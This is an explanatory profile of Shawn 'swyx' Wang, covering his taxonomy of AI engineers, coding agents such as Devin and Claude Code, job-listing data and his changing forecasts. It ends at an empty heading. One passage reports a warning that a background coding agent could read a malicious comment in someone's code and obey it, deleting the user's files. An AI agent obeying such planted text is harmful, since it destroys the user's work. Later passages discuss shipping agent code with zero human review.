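# Shawn Wang on how AI coding tools will change software engineering work

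## Shawn Wang and his three kinds of AI engineer

Shawn Wang, better known online as swyx, is a Singaporean software developer, writer and conference organiser who lives in San Francisco. In 2023 he popularised the job title "AI engineer" for software engineers who build products on existing AI models rather than train models themselves. He thinks AI creates a new engineering specialty rather than ending the profession, but he also expects AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks by themselves, to do a growing share of the engineering. In October 2023 he presented a classification that reflects both views, sorting AI engineers into three kinds, one of which is an AI agent.

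### Career and interests

Wang came to programming from finance. He traded derivatives at Standard Chartered and then analysed technology shares for the hedge fund Balyasny, according to *swyx*, his conference AI Engineer's biography of him. In 2016 he became a product manager. He was frustrated that he couldn't build his own ideas and had to persuade engineers to build them, so he spent 2017 learning to code. He wrote software at the investment firm Two Sigma, then moved into developer relations, teaching outside programmers to use a company's tools, at Netlify, Amazon Web Services, Temporal and Airbyte. In those years he wrote and spoke largely about front-end programming, the part of a website that runs in the visitor's browser. He helped run the Reddit forum for React and co-founded a society for Svelte, two rival toolkits for building web pages.

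That background shows in his evidence, which is mostly what he sees developers try, buy and talk about. In *How Shawn (swyx) Wang Defines the AI Engineer*, a July 2025 interview with Kate Holterhoff, an analyst at the research firm RedMonk, he said that the people who succeed at building AI products have different backgrounds from machine-learning specialists, and he called this observation "anthropology". He sees many developers through his work. He started the newsletter Latent Space in 2022, added a podcast with Alessio Fanelli in 2023, and founded the AI Engineer conferences with Benjamin Dunphy the same year. According to his website, Latent Space has more than 200,000 subscribers across all channels, and the conferences have more than 15,000 in-person attendees.

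Wang earns money from several of the things he writes about. He is chief executive of the conference business and sells sponsorship of the conferences and Latent Space. In September 2025 he joined Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. He announced the move in a post titled *Cognition* on the day the company made a new funding round public, which TBPN Digest's *Cognition AI closes $400M at $10.2B valuation* (2025) dates to 8 September. Most of his small company, Smol AI, went with him, but Latent Space and the conferences were not part of the deal. An April 2026 episode of Jacob Effron's podcast, *Has AI Infra Stabilized, FM Vibe Shift*, still introduced him as an "operator at Cognition", but according to the conference biography he later became an adviser.

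Wang's shares matter more than his change of role. In *Advising & investing*, a list of 62 investments on his website, he names Temporal and Cognition as his largest holdings. Cognition's valuation rose from $10.2 billion when he joined to $48 billion in September 2026, according to Turing Post. He has also invested in StackBlitz, whose product Bolt builds web apps from a written description, and in Datalab, which sells models that read documents. He disclosed both stakes in Latent Space's *The Tiny Teams Playbook*, where he presented the two companies as examples for others. He says he doesn't guarantee companies he has backed a place in Latent Space or at the conferences, but concedes that knowing them well makes him more likely to feature them.

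Wang has a commercial interest both in people who consider themselves AI engineers, because they buy tickets to his conferences, and in Cognition's software, which does engineering work. These interests are reasons to give less weight to his praise of Devin since he joined Cognition and, to a lesser degree, to his confidence that the human job title will last. Still, after joining the company, he said on the podcast Scaling DevTools that the five or six leading coding agents were all good and competed on "stupid minor differences". He presented his classification at his own first conference in October 2023, but it owes nothing to Cognition, whose founders date the company to the following month.

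### What the tools do

Autocomplete is the oldest of these AI coding tools. GitHub Copilot, the best-known example, predicts the next few lines while a programmer types and shows them in grey. The programmer presses a key to add them to the program or keeps typing to ignore them.

Cursor is an AI code editor, a program for writing and searching code with a built-in model that can read the project's files. A programmer can ask in plain words for a change, such as adding a date filter to a page, and Cursor proposes edits to several files at once, marking the additions and deletions for approval. Cursor also has autocomplete, which Latent Space grouped with Copilot in a May 2026 article as part of a "first wave" of tools that made developers faster but kept them heavily involved.

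Given a goal, a coding agent writes code and also runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, often over many rounds. Anthropic's Claude Code does this on the programmer's own computer, while Cognition's Devin does it on a separate machine in the cloud. Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, said in Every's *How Cognition Built the World's First Coding Agent Before Claude Code* that Claude Code takes the wheel of your computer, while Devin is more like an engineer at the next desk. A user can give Devin a task in the chat program Slack and turn to something else. Devin drafts a plan, installs what it needs, edits files and runs tests, then returns a pull request, a proposed set of changes for someone to check before they join the main code. Programmers call an agent that works in the background like this asynchronous.

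The products now overlap. Cognition sells Devin for the desktop and the command line as well as the cloud, so the categories describe ways of working better than they describe brands.

### smol developer

Wang tried to build his own agent before Devin or Claude Code came out. According to AI Agent Knowledge Base's *Smol Developer*, he released smol developer in May 2023, and the project has more than 12,200 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The program turned a written specification into a complete codebase. An early README for smol-ai's *smol developer* describes it as under 200 lines of Python and prompts, and as a prototype "junior developer" that does not "overpromise AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task).

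A user of smol developer began by describing in English what the app should do, adding snippets of code where precision mattered. The demonstration was a Chrome browser extension that opened a small window and summarised the page on screen. The tool sent the description to a model (Wang recommended GPT-4) and asked which files the program would need. It then asked the model to list everything the files had to share, such as the names of buttons and functions. Wang added this step because a single mismatch between files made the whole program fail. The model then wrote each file in a separate request that included the list. Several requests ran at once, and the files were written in two to four minutes.

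The user then ran the app and read the code. If it did the wrong thing, the user added a sentence to the specification. If it crashed, the user pasted in the error message, much as one would file a bug report for a colleague. The next run deleted the generated code and rewrote every file, unless the user asked for only one. A separate script could read the whole codebase together with an error and suggest a specific fix. The README told users to take over the code themselves once the AI got in the way, with "no hurt feelings".

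smol developer was not yet a coding agent in the present sense, because it did not run its own code or read its own errors. Wang listed that as a future direction. In the meantime the person at the keyboard did the half of the loop that Claude Code and Devin have since taken over.

When Wang retried the same program a week after his first tests, through the same model services, it could no longer do what had impressed him. He lost faith and moved on to other projects, including AI News, a daily newsletter that language models mostly compile. Two years later he gave the episode as a personal reason for joining Cognition. He wrote that Devin was what smol developer should have become if he had had the skills or believed in it hard enough.

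### The three kinds and the self-driving test

Wang described the three kinds of AI engineer in the October 2023 keynote *The 1,000x AI Engineer*. An AI-enhanced engineer is a human programmer who uses AI coding tools (he cited Copilot). An AI product engineer is a human programmer who builds products that contain AI (he cited the image generator Midjourney). An AI engineer agent is an AI system that does software engineering itself.

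He had no working example for the agent category. He named AutoGPT, an experiment in which a model set itself tasks and tried to carry them out, and possibly Ghostwriter, a coding assistant from the company Replit. In a talk late that year, *The Rise of the AI Engineer* (2023), he said that AutoGPT had become more popular than some of the most widely used software in the world, even though it had no actual production users. By July 2025 he was putting Devin in the agent category, and he told Holterhoff that he had not had to change the scheme in two years.

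Wang borrowed the car industry's scale of driving automation to distinguish assistance from replacement. At level two, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road all the time. At level three, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver takes over when prompted. Wang applies the same distinction to software, asking whether the human is in the loop or only the fallback.

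Suppose an online shop's AI assistant tells customers they have 60 days to return goods, but the shop has cut the period to 30. The error occurs because the shop's code gives the model an old policy page. The programmer who maintains the assistant is an AI product engineer, whatever tools she uses. She could fix the bug by hand: find the text the model received, point the code at the current page, and add a question about returns to her pre-release checks.

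If she does the same repair in Cursor, she is an AI-enhanced engineer as well. Cursor proposes the edit, and she stays in the loop by reading and accepting every change before it takes effect. She could instead send the complaint to Devin in Slack and do something else while it works. Devin reads the code, makes the change, runs the tests and opens a pull request, the sequence that AI Engineer's *Cognition* describes for a bug fix. In this case the AI engineer agent does the engineering, and she steps in if it gets stuck.

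The kinds overlap. "AI product engineer" describes what someone is building, while the other two labels describe who does the building. The self-driving test is only about who does the building.

Pull requests also make the test harder to apply than it looks. A programmer who has to read every pull request before it joins the main code is still in the loop, though once per task instead of once per edit. According to Turing Post, Cognition itself keeps a human responsible for what goes in. On a strict reading, a team that uses Devin that way has not reached level three. It would have to change its rules to let routine fixes through and look only at the ones that fail.

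By 2025 Wang had loosened the test. He told Holterhoff that an all-or-nothing view was "too blasé", since AI tools had progressed from completing single lines to writing functions, then files, then whole programs. He said a company could already hire "10%" of an AI engineer, and that the share was heading for 15 or 20. He did not say how to measure those percentages, and they are best read as a figure of speech. He also expected the human engineer to become a manager of agents who "steps in as needed", which is a more senior version of the fallback role.

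### The "1,000x" figure

Wang half-jokingly presented the three kinds of engineer as rungs on a career ladder and imagined a tenfold improvement at each. He multiplied these to get 1,000, which gave the keynote its title. He took inspiration from *The 1000x Developer*, an episode by the venture capital firm a16z with Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, and from a remark he attributed to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about seeing such engineers at the company every day. The conference's write-up of the keynote calls the number an invitation to think bigger and says that nobody measured it.

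The calculation would not be a valid measurement anyway, because gains multiply only when each one applies to the whole job. If a programmer spends 40% of the week writing code and a tool makes that part ten times faster, the week's work still takes 64% as long as before, a gain of about 1.6 times. The gains from different rungs also can't all be combined, since a programmer whose agent writes the code unaided is no longer typing and gets no benefit from autocomplete. Cognition claims a speedup of 8 to 15 times for Devin, according to TBPN Digest, but that claim covers laborious work such as migrations and testing, where an agent is most likely to do well. Wang closed the keynote by describing a different kind of tenfold engineer, one who teaches what they know to ten other people.

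### One title for a person and a machine

Holterhoff, an analyst who follows the subject for a living, had read what developers were saying about AI engineers and written her own definitions of the term. When Wang listed his three kinds, she told him it had never occurred to her to include agents. Most readers of Wang's forecasts probably also take "AI engineer" to mean only people, since even she did.

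The difference matters when discussing jobs. When Wang predicted in the keynote that AI engineers would outnumber machine-learning engineers, he meant people, so his prediction implied more human work. Cognition was describing a product when it launched Devin in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer", a phrase that Turing Post traces to Wang's essay of the previous June. A company can add a hundred AI engineers like Devin in an afternoon without hiring anyone. Both kinds can also work in one team, with experienced programmers getting more done than ever while an agent makes the small repairs that once went to a new recruit. The number of AI engineers in that team can grow whether or not it hires anyone.

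## Why he expects a new engineering specialty

Wang made his case for the human AI engineer in a June 2023 essay, *The Rise of the AI Engineer*, nine months before Devin appeared. He predicted that AI engineering would become a subdiscipline of software engineering and probably the most sought-after engineering job of the decade. He expected a distinct specialty rather than an extra skill for programmers because comparing models, learning the tools and following the research already looked to him like a full-time job.

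### The argument of the essay

Wang begins with foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models. He argues that their makers don't fully know what the models can do, so an outsider who spends enough time with one can find uses that researchers overlooked. His example is Jasper, a company that applied language models to copywriting. By this premise alone, any curious person could find such uses, and a copywriter could have made Jasper's discovery as easily as a programmer.

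His next premise is that a few large companies employ most of the scarce research talent, and that the companies that train models were buying up the chips. Other firms can't hire those researchers, but they can pay to use their models through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Someone has to write the program that makes the call, and that person doesn't need to know how to train a model.

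Renting a model also lets a company test an idea before gathering much data, an order of work Wang calls "fire, ready, aim". Suppose a company wants to sort customers' complaints by urgency. In the older method, its data scientists collect and label thousands of complaints, train a model on them, and only then find out whether the sorting helps anyone. With a foundation model, a programmer writes instructions in English, tries them on fifty complaints that afternoon, and gathers more data later if the idea works.

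His estimate of the savings is wrong. He supposes that 100 to 1,000 times as many people can build prototypes this way, each 10 to 100 times faster, and concludes that testing a product idea becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times cheaper. But multiplying people by speed gives the increase in the total number of ideas they could test, and the top of that range would be 100,000. The cost of testing each idea falls only by about as much as speed rises, which is 10 to 100 times.

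A product needs more than a prompt, however. The complaint sorter also has to fetch the complaints, protect customers' details, check the model's answers and respond sensibly when the model fails. Wang expects ordinary code to do all this, which best explains why the job should go to an engineer. He had considered the title "prompt engineer" but rejected it as too narrow. Employers seem to have agreed. *Prompt Engineer* (2025), a study of job listings from April 2025, found only 72 for prompt engineers, less than 0.5% of the listings across five data and AI roles.

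Finally, Wang argues from precedent. DevOps engineers, who automate the testing and release of software, and data engineers, who build the systems that move and store data, both split off from general software engineering. He thinks a group splits off once it has its own background, language, tools and products, and he saw all four among people building with language models. But he picked precedents that lasted. When Holterhoff brought up blockchain and metaverse engineers, two titles that didn't last, Wang replied that those people "were just early", but the same could be said of any failed title, so none could count against the pattern.

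### Five thousand researchers and fifty million engineers

In the best-known part of the essay, Wang estimated that the world had about 5,000 researchers working on large language models and about 50 million software engineers. He wrote that "supply constraints" meant a class of AI engineers would emerge between the two groups to meet demand. If 1% of the engineers specialised, there would be 500,000 AI engineers, or 100 for every researcher.

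In his October 2023 keynote, Swyx instead used a comparison group of roughly 100,000 data scientists and machine-learning engineers, who train, tune and deploy models. He compared them with the 100 million developers that GitHub claimed, while allowing that the true figure might be 40 or 50 million. If the same 1% of 50 million developers became AI engineers, there would be five for each of these specialists instead of 100. His prediction that AI engineers will be the larger group would still hold if only slightly more than one developer in 500 switched.

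Both versions count the people who could do the job but don't measure how many of them anyone will pay to do it. In 2019, language-model researchers were even scarcer and there were already tens of millions of software engineers, yet companies had little reason to hire AI engineers. The case for demand has to rest on Wang's other premises, that prototypes are now cheap and that turning them into products takes a lot of code.

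Later figures do show demand, though on a smaller scale than the pool. Collab365's *AI engineer becomes fastest-growing job title for young workers again* (2026), summarising a LinkedIn report, gives a figure of 75,000 US listings for AI engineers from 2023 to 2025. The World Economic Forum (2026) gives a much larger figure, 1.3 million new roles, but that also counts other jobs, including data annotators, who label examples for training models.

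### The forecast about job listings

In June 2023, Wang wrote that the job site Indeed had ten times as many listings for machine-learning engineers as for AI engineers, and he predicted that the ratio would invert in five years. Read literally, that means ten AI engineer listings for each machine-learning one by June 2028. On a looser reading, there only have to be more listings for AI engineers than for machine-learning engineers.

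Indeed's own research doesn't settle the matter. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) reported that listings for machine-learning engineers were 59% above their early-2020 level, though 47% below their 2022 peak. Listings for the hybrid title "AI/ML engineer" had grown by 334% since the start of 2020, according to CIO Dive. A ratio can't be calculated from growth rates without the number of listings, and the hybrid title could be counted on either side of the comparison.

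The closest thing to a direct count comes from InterviewStack, which runs a job board and offers interview practice. *AI Engineer Skills Companies Want in 2026* (Gnana, 2026) counted 3,449 active AI engineer listings on the board in May 2026, while the company's *AI Engineer in 2026* (2026) gave a figure of 4,155. *AI Is Rewriting the Machine Learning Engineer Job in 2026* (Gnana, 2026) counted 3,849 listings for machine-learning engineers in June. So three years into the forecast, the two job titles had similar numbers of listings.

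If Indeed's listings even roughly resemble InterviewStack's, the looser forecast is on course and may already have come true, but the literal one is probably not on course. Going from one in ten to parity in three years means AI engineer listings slightly more than doubled each year relative to the others. To reach ten to one by June 2028, that ratio would have to more than triple each year.

LinkedIn's figures are also inconclusive. AI engineer topped the site's 2026 list of fastest-growing jobs, but Outlook Business' *AI Roles Lead LinkedIn’s Fastest-Growing Jobs in 2026* (2026) gives "machine learning engineer" as another name for the same job. In 52% of machine-learning engineer listings on InterviewStack, employers asked for both traditional machine learning and the newer generative skills, and Gnana concluded that the old title was coming to include the new work. Meanwhile, "AI engineer"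 had come to mean something close to Wang's definition, someone who takes a foundation model, builds the surrounding software and puts it into a product.

Wang expected AI engineering to feel inferior to people with machine-learning backgrounds "for a long while". Advertised pay only weakly supports this. MobiusEngine's *AI jobs post a median $170,500 a year*, an analysis of US listings from September and October 2026, found a higher median for machine-learning engineers, $205,000. But among 147 employers that advertised both kinds of job, 62 offered more for the AI titles and 62 offered less, so the difference came from which companies were hiring.

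### Forward deployed engineers

The fastest-growing form of the role goes by a different name, forward deployed engineer. These engineers work inside a client's organisation, adapting a supplier's software to how the client works. Palantir, the data-analysis company, pioneered the job about two decades ago by sending engineers to government sites with closed networks. AI companies have revived it because a general-purpose model needs a lot of customising before it can handle, say, one bank's disputed card payments.

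Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026) cites Indeed data showing that listings for the role rose from 643 in April 2025 to 5,330 a year later. Fortune (2026), using figures from the labour-market firm Lightcast, reported that listings from January to August 2026 were up more than 1,000% on the same months of 2025, while all technology listings rose 13%. The growth started from a small base, but 5,330 openings on one site show real demand.

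The work fits Wang's premise about code around the model. Natalie Meurer leads more than 120 such engineers, called agent engineers, at Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. In Latent Space's *Forward Deployed Engineers and the future of software engineering*, she said that most customer-specific work is coordinating models and connecting them to the customer's systems and procedures, with less work on the models themselves. Sierra's chief executive, Bret Taylor, told the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly that the job looks a little like front-end web development. Wang had made a similar point to Holterhoff, saying that the people who build what users see have an advantage over data scientists in AI products.

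Meurer's views on specialisation support Wang less. She said the term "forward deployed engineer" covers so many skills that it can become almost nonsensical, and she leans towards thinking that generalists will become more valuable.

Andrew Ng, who teaches some of the most popular online courses in machine learning, expects the opposite. In *Forward Deployed Engineers and the Future of AI Engineering*, he predicted that AI engineering would split into specialties, as software engineering once did. He also expects far more jobs for AI engineers than for forward deployed ones, because companies want their own staff on most projects and don't want a supplier's engineers to tie them to its product. Ng's support for Wang's view is unexpected, because in the 2023 essay Wang guaranteed that none of the successful AI engineers he named had done the equivalent of Ng's courses.

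### Will AI write all the software?

If AI does all the programming, a new programming specialty won't last long. Matt Welsh, a computer scientist who has worked as an engineer at Google, is the best-known proponent of the view that it will, which he calls the end of programming. Loukides (2023) writes in *Fearing the Wrong Thing* that Welsh expects language models to eventually eliminate programming as we know it and is excited about that.

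In a July 2025 conversation with Holterhoff, Wang called the idea that AI will write all software "very sloppy thinking" and attributed it to people who don't do the work. He didn't name Welsh, and this is a poor reply to him because Welsh has done the work. Wang's better point was that anyone who builds AI products finds there is a lot to learn and get right. This was true in 2025, but it doesn't show how much of the work an AI system could learn to do.

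Loukides, who writes for O'Reilly's company, gave a fuller answer. He estimated that programmers spend about 20% of their time writing code, so a tool that wrote all of it would save them only a fifth of their work. They spend the rest of their time finding out what users need, designing, testing, debugging and checking security. His reasoning was reasonable for the tools of 2023, but coding agents now test and debug too, so they can shorten much more than a fifth of the job.

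Wang and Welsh are also closer than "sloppy thinking" suggests. Wang wrote in the 2023 essay that AI systems would do more and more engineering until, in a "distant future", we could no longer tell them from human engineers, and Welsh's timing is "eventually". They disagree mostly about how long the stage before then will last. Wang told Holterhoff that reasonable people could put the arrival of AI co-workers anywhere from the year they spoke to a century away.

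### Is the title empty?

Another objection, from a reader who commented on the essay at Latent Space, is that "no new role is needed" because a good developer will learn the new skills anyway. Holterhoff raised the same objection, asking whether, if every engineer will use AI, we should just call them engineers.

Wang answered that this would mean specialising brings no reward. He said that someone who spends a hundred hours a week on a set of techniques will be better at them than someone who doesn't, just as a front-end developer is better than a generalist at front-end work. He admitted that he had no "objective evidence" for this and that "you just have to believe" specialisation means something.

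The principle is hard to dispute, but it applies only while most engineers are working on other things. Wang acknowledged this in his career advice in the same interview, saying it was easy to get ahead with language models because everyone else had day jobs that didn't involve them. Those jobs have since changed. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 47% of software development listings on Indeed mentioned AI in April 2026. The recruiting-software company Ashby (2026) found AI in more than half of technical job descriptions, though most listings still left it out of the title.

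Wang could have answered the objection better with his own classification. The objection holds for AI-enhanced engineers, since a title that covers everyone who codes with an assistant will soon cover nearly every programmer. It is much weaker against AI product engineers, because a programmer can use Cursor all day on payroll software and never learn how to test whether a model's answers are reliable.

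Pay data is the closest available substitute for the missing evidence. MobiusEngine looked at 466 employers that advertised both jobs with AI titles and jobs for data scientists, data engineers and data analysts. At 331 of them, the AI jobs offered more, typically by 20%. Wang would need the same comparison with ordinary software engineers, and even that would measure what employers will pay for a specialist rather than how much better the specialist performs.

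Wang's own publication, Latent Space, has since moved towards the objectors. *5 Trends That Defined AI Engineering at World’s Fair 2026* (2026), another writer's report on his conference, calls it "almost beside the point" whether "AI engineer" has become a formal title everywhere, because the term now describes where software engineering as a whole is heading. If so, Wang was right about the work but will have been wrong to expect a separate specialty.

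### The last job

In the interview with Holterhoff, Wang said the engineer will be the last job, a claim he called a "fun sound bite." He argued that research scientists are finished once they have trained the model, but engineers then have to build the systems that use it to do other people's jobs, eventually including the research scientist's. Engineers are "definitionally" last, he said, because they automate everyone else's work.

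Wang's argument uses "engineer" in two different senses. If automating any job takes engineering, there will be engineering to do for as long as there are jobs to automate, but humans won't necessarily do it. Wang's own third kind of AI engineer is a machine. If an agent can build the system that replaces an accountant, the company doesn't need a human engineer to build it.

Engineers can also automate their own work before anyone else's, and the companies selling coding agents are trying to do that. Engineers would be sure to come last only if nobody could automate engineering until every other job had been automated, and Wang gives no reason to think so.

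He then said the process would end with an AI research scientist that improves itself better than people can, until we can no longer understand such systems. A human engineer might well build the first version, but it's hard to see what that engineer would contribute to later versions.

The more modest claim that supervising agents is engineering work, as long as they need supervision, does hold up. Speakers at the 2026 conference called this the "outer loop", in which a person sets the direction and makes decisions while the agent carries out the task. But Latent Space also quoted Roland Gavrilescu, head of the start-up Introspection, who described an outer loop in which a second system studies and maintains the first. Even if people keep that work, the last job could employ very few of them.

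### O'Reilly's case from history

Tim O'Reilly also thinks human programmers will remain in demand, but his argument doesn't depend on a new specialty. He points out that programming has "ended" many times. The first programmers connected circuits by hand. Later programmers entered binary code with switches, then wrote assembly language, a readable shorthand for the machine's instructions, and then used languages that hid almost all of the machine's details. With Windows, most programmers no longer had to write code for each printer and modem, and tools such as WordPress let people make websites without programming at all. Each step made an old skill less necessary, yet the number of programmers grew, because more people bought software as it became cheaper.

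He applies the same reasoning to AI. If AI makes each programmer ten times as productive and the number of worthwhile things to program grows twentyfold, the world will need twice as many programmers. This result depends on the twentyfold growth, which O'Reilly assumes. If the opportunities grew only fivefold, the world would need half as many programmers.

Demand has historically moved in the direction he expects, but earlier tools left more of the work to people than agents do. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, doesn't decide what to build next or try another approach when a test fails. People had to do those things, so cheaper software meant more work for them. A coding agent does some of that extra work.

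O'Reilly also draws on the economic historian James Bessen's study of the early-1800s textile mills in Lowell, Massachusetts. Bessen found that the supposedly unskilled mill workers took about as long to reach full pay as apprentices in the old craft had, which suggests that they were learning different skills. O'Reilly concludes that programmers who learn the new tools will do well, though his company sells training to programmers, so he has an interest in that conclusion. But wages stayed flat or depressed for most of the first 50 years of the Industrial Revolution. Bessen attributed this partly to owners keeping the gains and partly to the decades workers and inventors needed to learn how to use the machines well.

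## How his view of coding agents changed

In 2023 Wang treated code-writing AI as one more tool for engineers. By April 2026 he was telling listeners to expect software that no human writes or reviews. He now expected agents to do most of the work much sooner than he once had, and he worried less about careless code.

### Cursor and the distant future

In the June 2023 essay, Wang expected fully capable AI engineers only in a "distant future". In the near term, he expected human engineers to use smol developer and similar code generators as tools.

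Two months later he and Fanelli interviewed Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, for Latent Space. In their introduction, they said Copilot wrote about 46% of the code in Microsoft's editor VS Code and asked how to get above 90%. Sanger thought that would take a new kind of editor, because nobody would want to accept 90% of a program one autocomplete suggestion at a time.

Sanger was less sure about agents. Cursor had experimented with them, and the main problem was that they produced a lot of code that was hard to verify. If the code had bugs, the user might have been better off writing it all by hand. Sanger wanted agents to work in small steps that a person could check at a glance.

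Wang brought up an earlier guest's answer to this problem: develop the specification, tests and code together, using the tests to settle what was correct. Sanger agreed that rigorous tests would help, but he doubted people would enjoy writing a huge description before seeing any results. He also warned that a background agent might read a malicious comment in someone's code and obey it, deleting the user's files. Wang thought such an agent would be safest on a sealed-off machine in the cloud, though he admitted he had trouble explaining how this "agent cloud" would differ from ordinary rented computing. Devin appeared seven months later with roughly that design.

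### Devin's first year

When Cognition launched Devin in March 2024, it reported a record score on SWE-bench, a test made of real problems from open-source projects. Devin solved 13.86% of the problems, or about one in seven, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*.

Wang tried Devin and told people to ignore anyone who hadn't. In an April 2024 thread that Turing Post summarises, he said he had used it as a "five-engineer team" to publish an iPhone app, move a project from React to Svelte and work on some games. He found it slow, expensive, bad at design and clumsy with Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, but it was still the best coding agent he had seen.

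A week later a programmer's YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs, argued that Cognition had staged part of its launch video, in which Devin appeared to complete a paid freelance job. Walden Yan, the co-founder who ran that demonstration, conceded that he hadn't copied the client's request word for word. Wang could still be right about Devin, since he was describing his own projects. But one thread, known secondhand, is weak evidence of what he thought in 2024.

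An outside test the following January was much less favourable. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), researchers at the AI lab Answer.AI reported that only three of their 20 tasks had succeeded. In one failure, they asked Devin to follow links on Google Scholar and collect an author's 25 most recent papers, but it got stuck trying to read the web pages. Turing Post, which quotes a success rate of about 15% from that month, concludes that an agent can't make up for a vaguely defined task. The Google Scholar task wasn't vague, so some of the fault must have been Devin's.

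### Four kinds of tool

By May 2025 there were enough products for Wang's publication to sort them. Latent Space's *Claude Code*, an interview with two of that tool's makers, divided the market into four:

- AI code editors, such as Cursor and Windsurf
- vibe-coding platforms, such as Bolt and Lovable, which turn a description into a working app
- "teammate agents", such as Devin
- command-line agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which a programmer runs by typing in a text window

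Only the teammate agents came with a warning, that they gave "mixed results". Wang joined the maker of one of them four months later.

The introduction was more favorable to Claude Code, praising it for giving programmers direct access to Anthropic's model and for combining easily with other programs. Claude Code cost more than Cursor, though. Users spent an average of $6 a day, or about $120 over 20 working days, compared with $20 a month for Cursor. Wang said the usual advice was to start with a cheap, simple tool and move up to Claude Code when that failed, but part of him wanted to give the job to every tool at once.

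He also asked how much of its own code Claude Code had written. Boris Cherny, its lead engineer, said 80 to 90%. His colleague Cat Wu added that people reviewed a lot of that code, and Cherny said he still preferred to make intricate changes to the program's data structures by hand.

### Ten per cent of an engineer

Wang's own estimate two months later, the "10%" of an AI engineer that he mentioned to Holterhoff, was much lower. He was thinking mainly of agents doing routine work, such as changing the wording on a button, writing tests or drafting documentation, which he said took up a lot of engineers' time. People still wrote business-critical software, and he called the security problems of AI-written code "huge".

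The two estimates don't necessarily conflict. Cherny was counting code in one product whose engineers knew the tool better than anyone, while Wang was talking about how much of an engineer's whole job a company could replace. An agent can write 80% of the code while people do most of the deciding and checking.

In the same interview Wang complained about vibe coding, which means describing what you want to an AI and paying little attention to the code it writes. Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who coined the phrase, is a mentor of his, but Wang thought Karpathy had done the industry a disservice by making it sound cool. He said people were using it to excuse sloppiness and stopping when a program was 80% finished, although the last 20% was most of the work. If the software then harmed someone, he said, the person who released it was responsible, not the model.

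He liked that the technique let more people make software, and he was glad if one person could do the work of five. But he objected to judging the result by the number of lines of code, which he called a "proxy" for useful software.

### Code AGI

When Wang joined Cognition in September 2025, he made a bolder forecast, that "code AGI", an AI that could match people at software engineering, would take 20% of the time needed for full AGI and capture 80% of its value. If full AGI were 25 years away, code AGI would arrive in five. He didn't calculate the percentages but took them from the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that a small share of the effort often produces most of the result. Without a date for full AGI, the forecast doesn't give a date for code AGI.

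According to a Chinese-language summary of swyx's post, one of his reasons was that code can be checked automatically, so an agent can try again thousands of times without waiting for a person's opinion. A legal strategy or an advertisement can't be checked this way. Another was that people who build coding agents use them all day, so they notice the faults and can use the agents to help fix them. He also thought companies wanted far more software than they had been able to afford.

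Automatic checks help an agent learn, but a test only covers what someone thought to put in it. In the example of the shop's changed returns period, an assistant that still offered customers 60 days would pass a test written under the old policy. Someone has to notice that the policy has changed and update the test. Having builders use their own agent also helps most with software like theirs. Cognition's engineers will soon find out if Devin handles a web service badly, but they may never see it fail on a hospital's 30-year-old billing system.

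The claim about value is the weakest part. Even if code AGI creates enormous value, the companies selling it will keep most of that value only if they don't have to compete on price. Wang himself thought the leading coding agents differed only in minor ways.

Wang also preferred Cognition to its competitors because he favoured asynchronous agents and thought Slack was the best place to use them. He observed that people who run several copies of Claude Code soon want to build a screen for managing them all. He took this as a sign that programmers would end up wanting something like Devin, though it was equally a sign that Anthropic could build such a screen itself.

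### Agent labs

Wang calls companies like Cognition "agent labs". *The Agent Labs Thesis*, a late 2025 Latent Space essay, defines them as companies that mainly research and sell agents, while model labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic mainly research and sell models. An agent lab starts with a product built on other companies' models and trains its own later, if at all. Cursor, for example, spent two years learning what its users needed before it worked on a model. Wang argued that agent labs could charge $2,000 a month, or per result, because their agents measurably replace some human labour.

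In the essay, Wang also says that model labs want an agent to run alone for as many hours as possible, while agent labs care more about speed and letting a person inspect and steer the work. So as late as the end of 2025, he was presenting human control as a selling point of companies like his employer.

He acknowledged that the distinction might not last, since Claude Code is in effect an agent lab inside a model lab. In the April 2026 conversation with Effron, published as Latent Space's *AIE Europe Debrief + Agent Labs Thesis* (2026), he said things would most likely stay as they were, with two big players, Anthropic and OpenAI, and a range of smaller ones serving customers the big two didn't. This forecast was unflattering to Cognition, which makes it more credible than his praise of Devin. He still rated Claude Code above Codex in his own use, though he thought the differences were small.

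### Code that no one writes or reviews

Wang told Effron that he had first come across "zero human-written code" at Cognition five months earlier, around November 2025, when the idea seemed less reasonable than it did by April. He said the next frontier, "zero human review", sounded just as crazy now. It means that a company puts an agent's code into its product without anyone reading it. Programmers call this a dark factory, after factories that need no lights because nobody works in them. Wang credited the term to the software company StrongDM and the programmer Simon Willison.

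He said very few companies were doing this, though OpenAI was exploring it. He considered it the only way to produce software on a much larger scale. Companies would first need far more automated testing, he said, and then software would be so cheap and disposable that quantity would lead to quality.

That could happen if an agent writes five versions of a feature and the company keeps the best one. But someone or something has to recognise the best one, which is the problem Sanger described in 2023. Better tests would reduce that problem and move much of the human work from reading code to deciding what the tests should require.

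Wang's attitude to sloppy work changed more than his forecast. In July 2025 he complained that vibe coding excused it. In April 2026 he said the "cynics" who dismissed AI's output as slop would not be the people who did best that year. He described employers who rewarded staff for using more AI, whatever the quality, and called this sloppy but "net fine" because people were still using AI too little. His example was an OpenAI engineer who used about $10,000 worth of AI a day at market prices. Wang said much of the output was probably slop, but the engineer would discover a new capability before more careful people did.

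He was more cautious with his own business. His conference company pays about $200,000 a year for software to manage events and sponsors, and he thought he could build a replacement for about $2,000. He hadn't done it because he couldn't persuade the rest of his team. He could see why they might object to a colleague building 80% of a system in a weekend and leaving everyone else to deal with the rest, which had been his own complaint about vibe coding nine months earlier. He expected to put off the switch for perhaps one year, but not five.

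A month later, his own publication, Latent Space, gave a stronger reason for keeping human reviewers. The notes to *The Age of Async Agents*, his May 2026 podcast with Walden Yan and the consultant Cole Murray, say that vibe coding with automatic approval breaks down after about two weeks, with the codebase "regressing to your worst engineer".

### Cognition's figures

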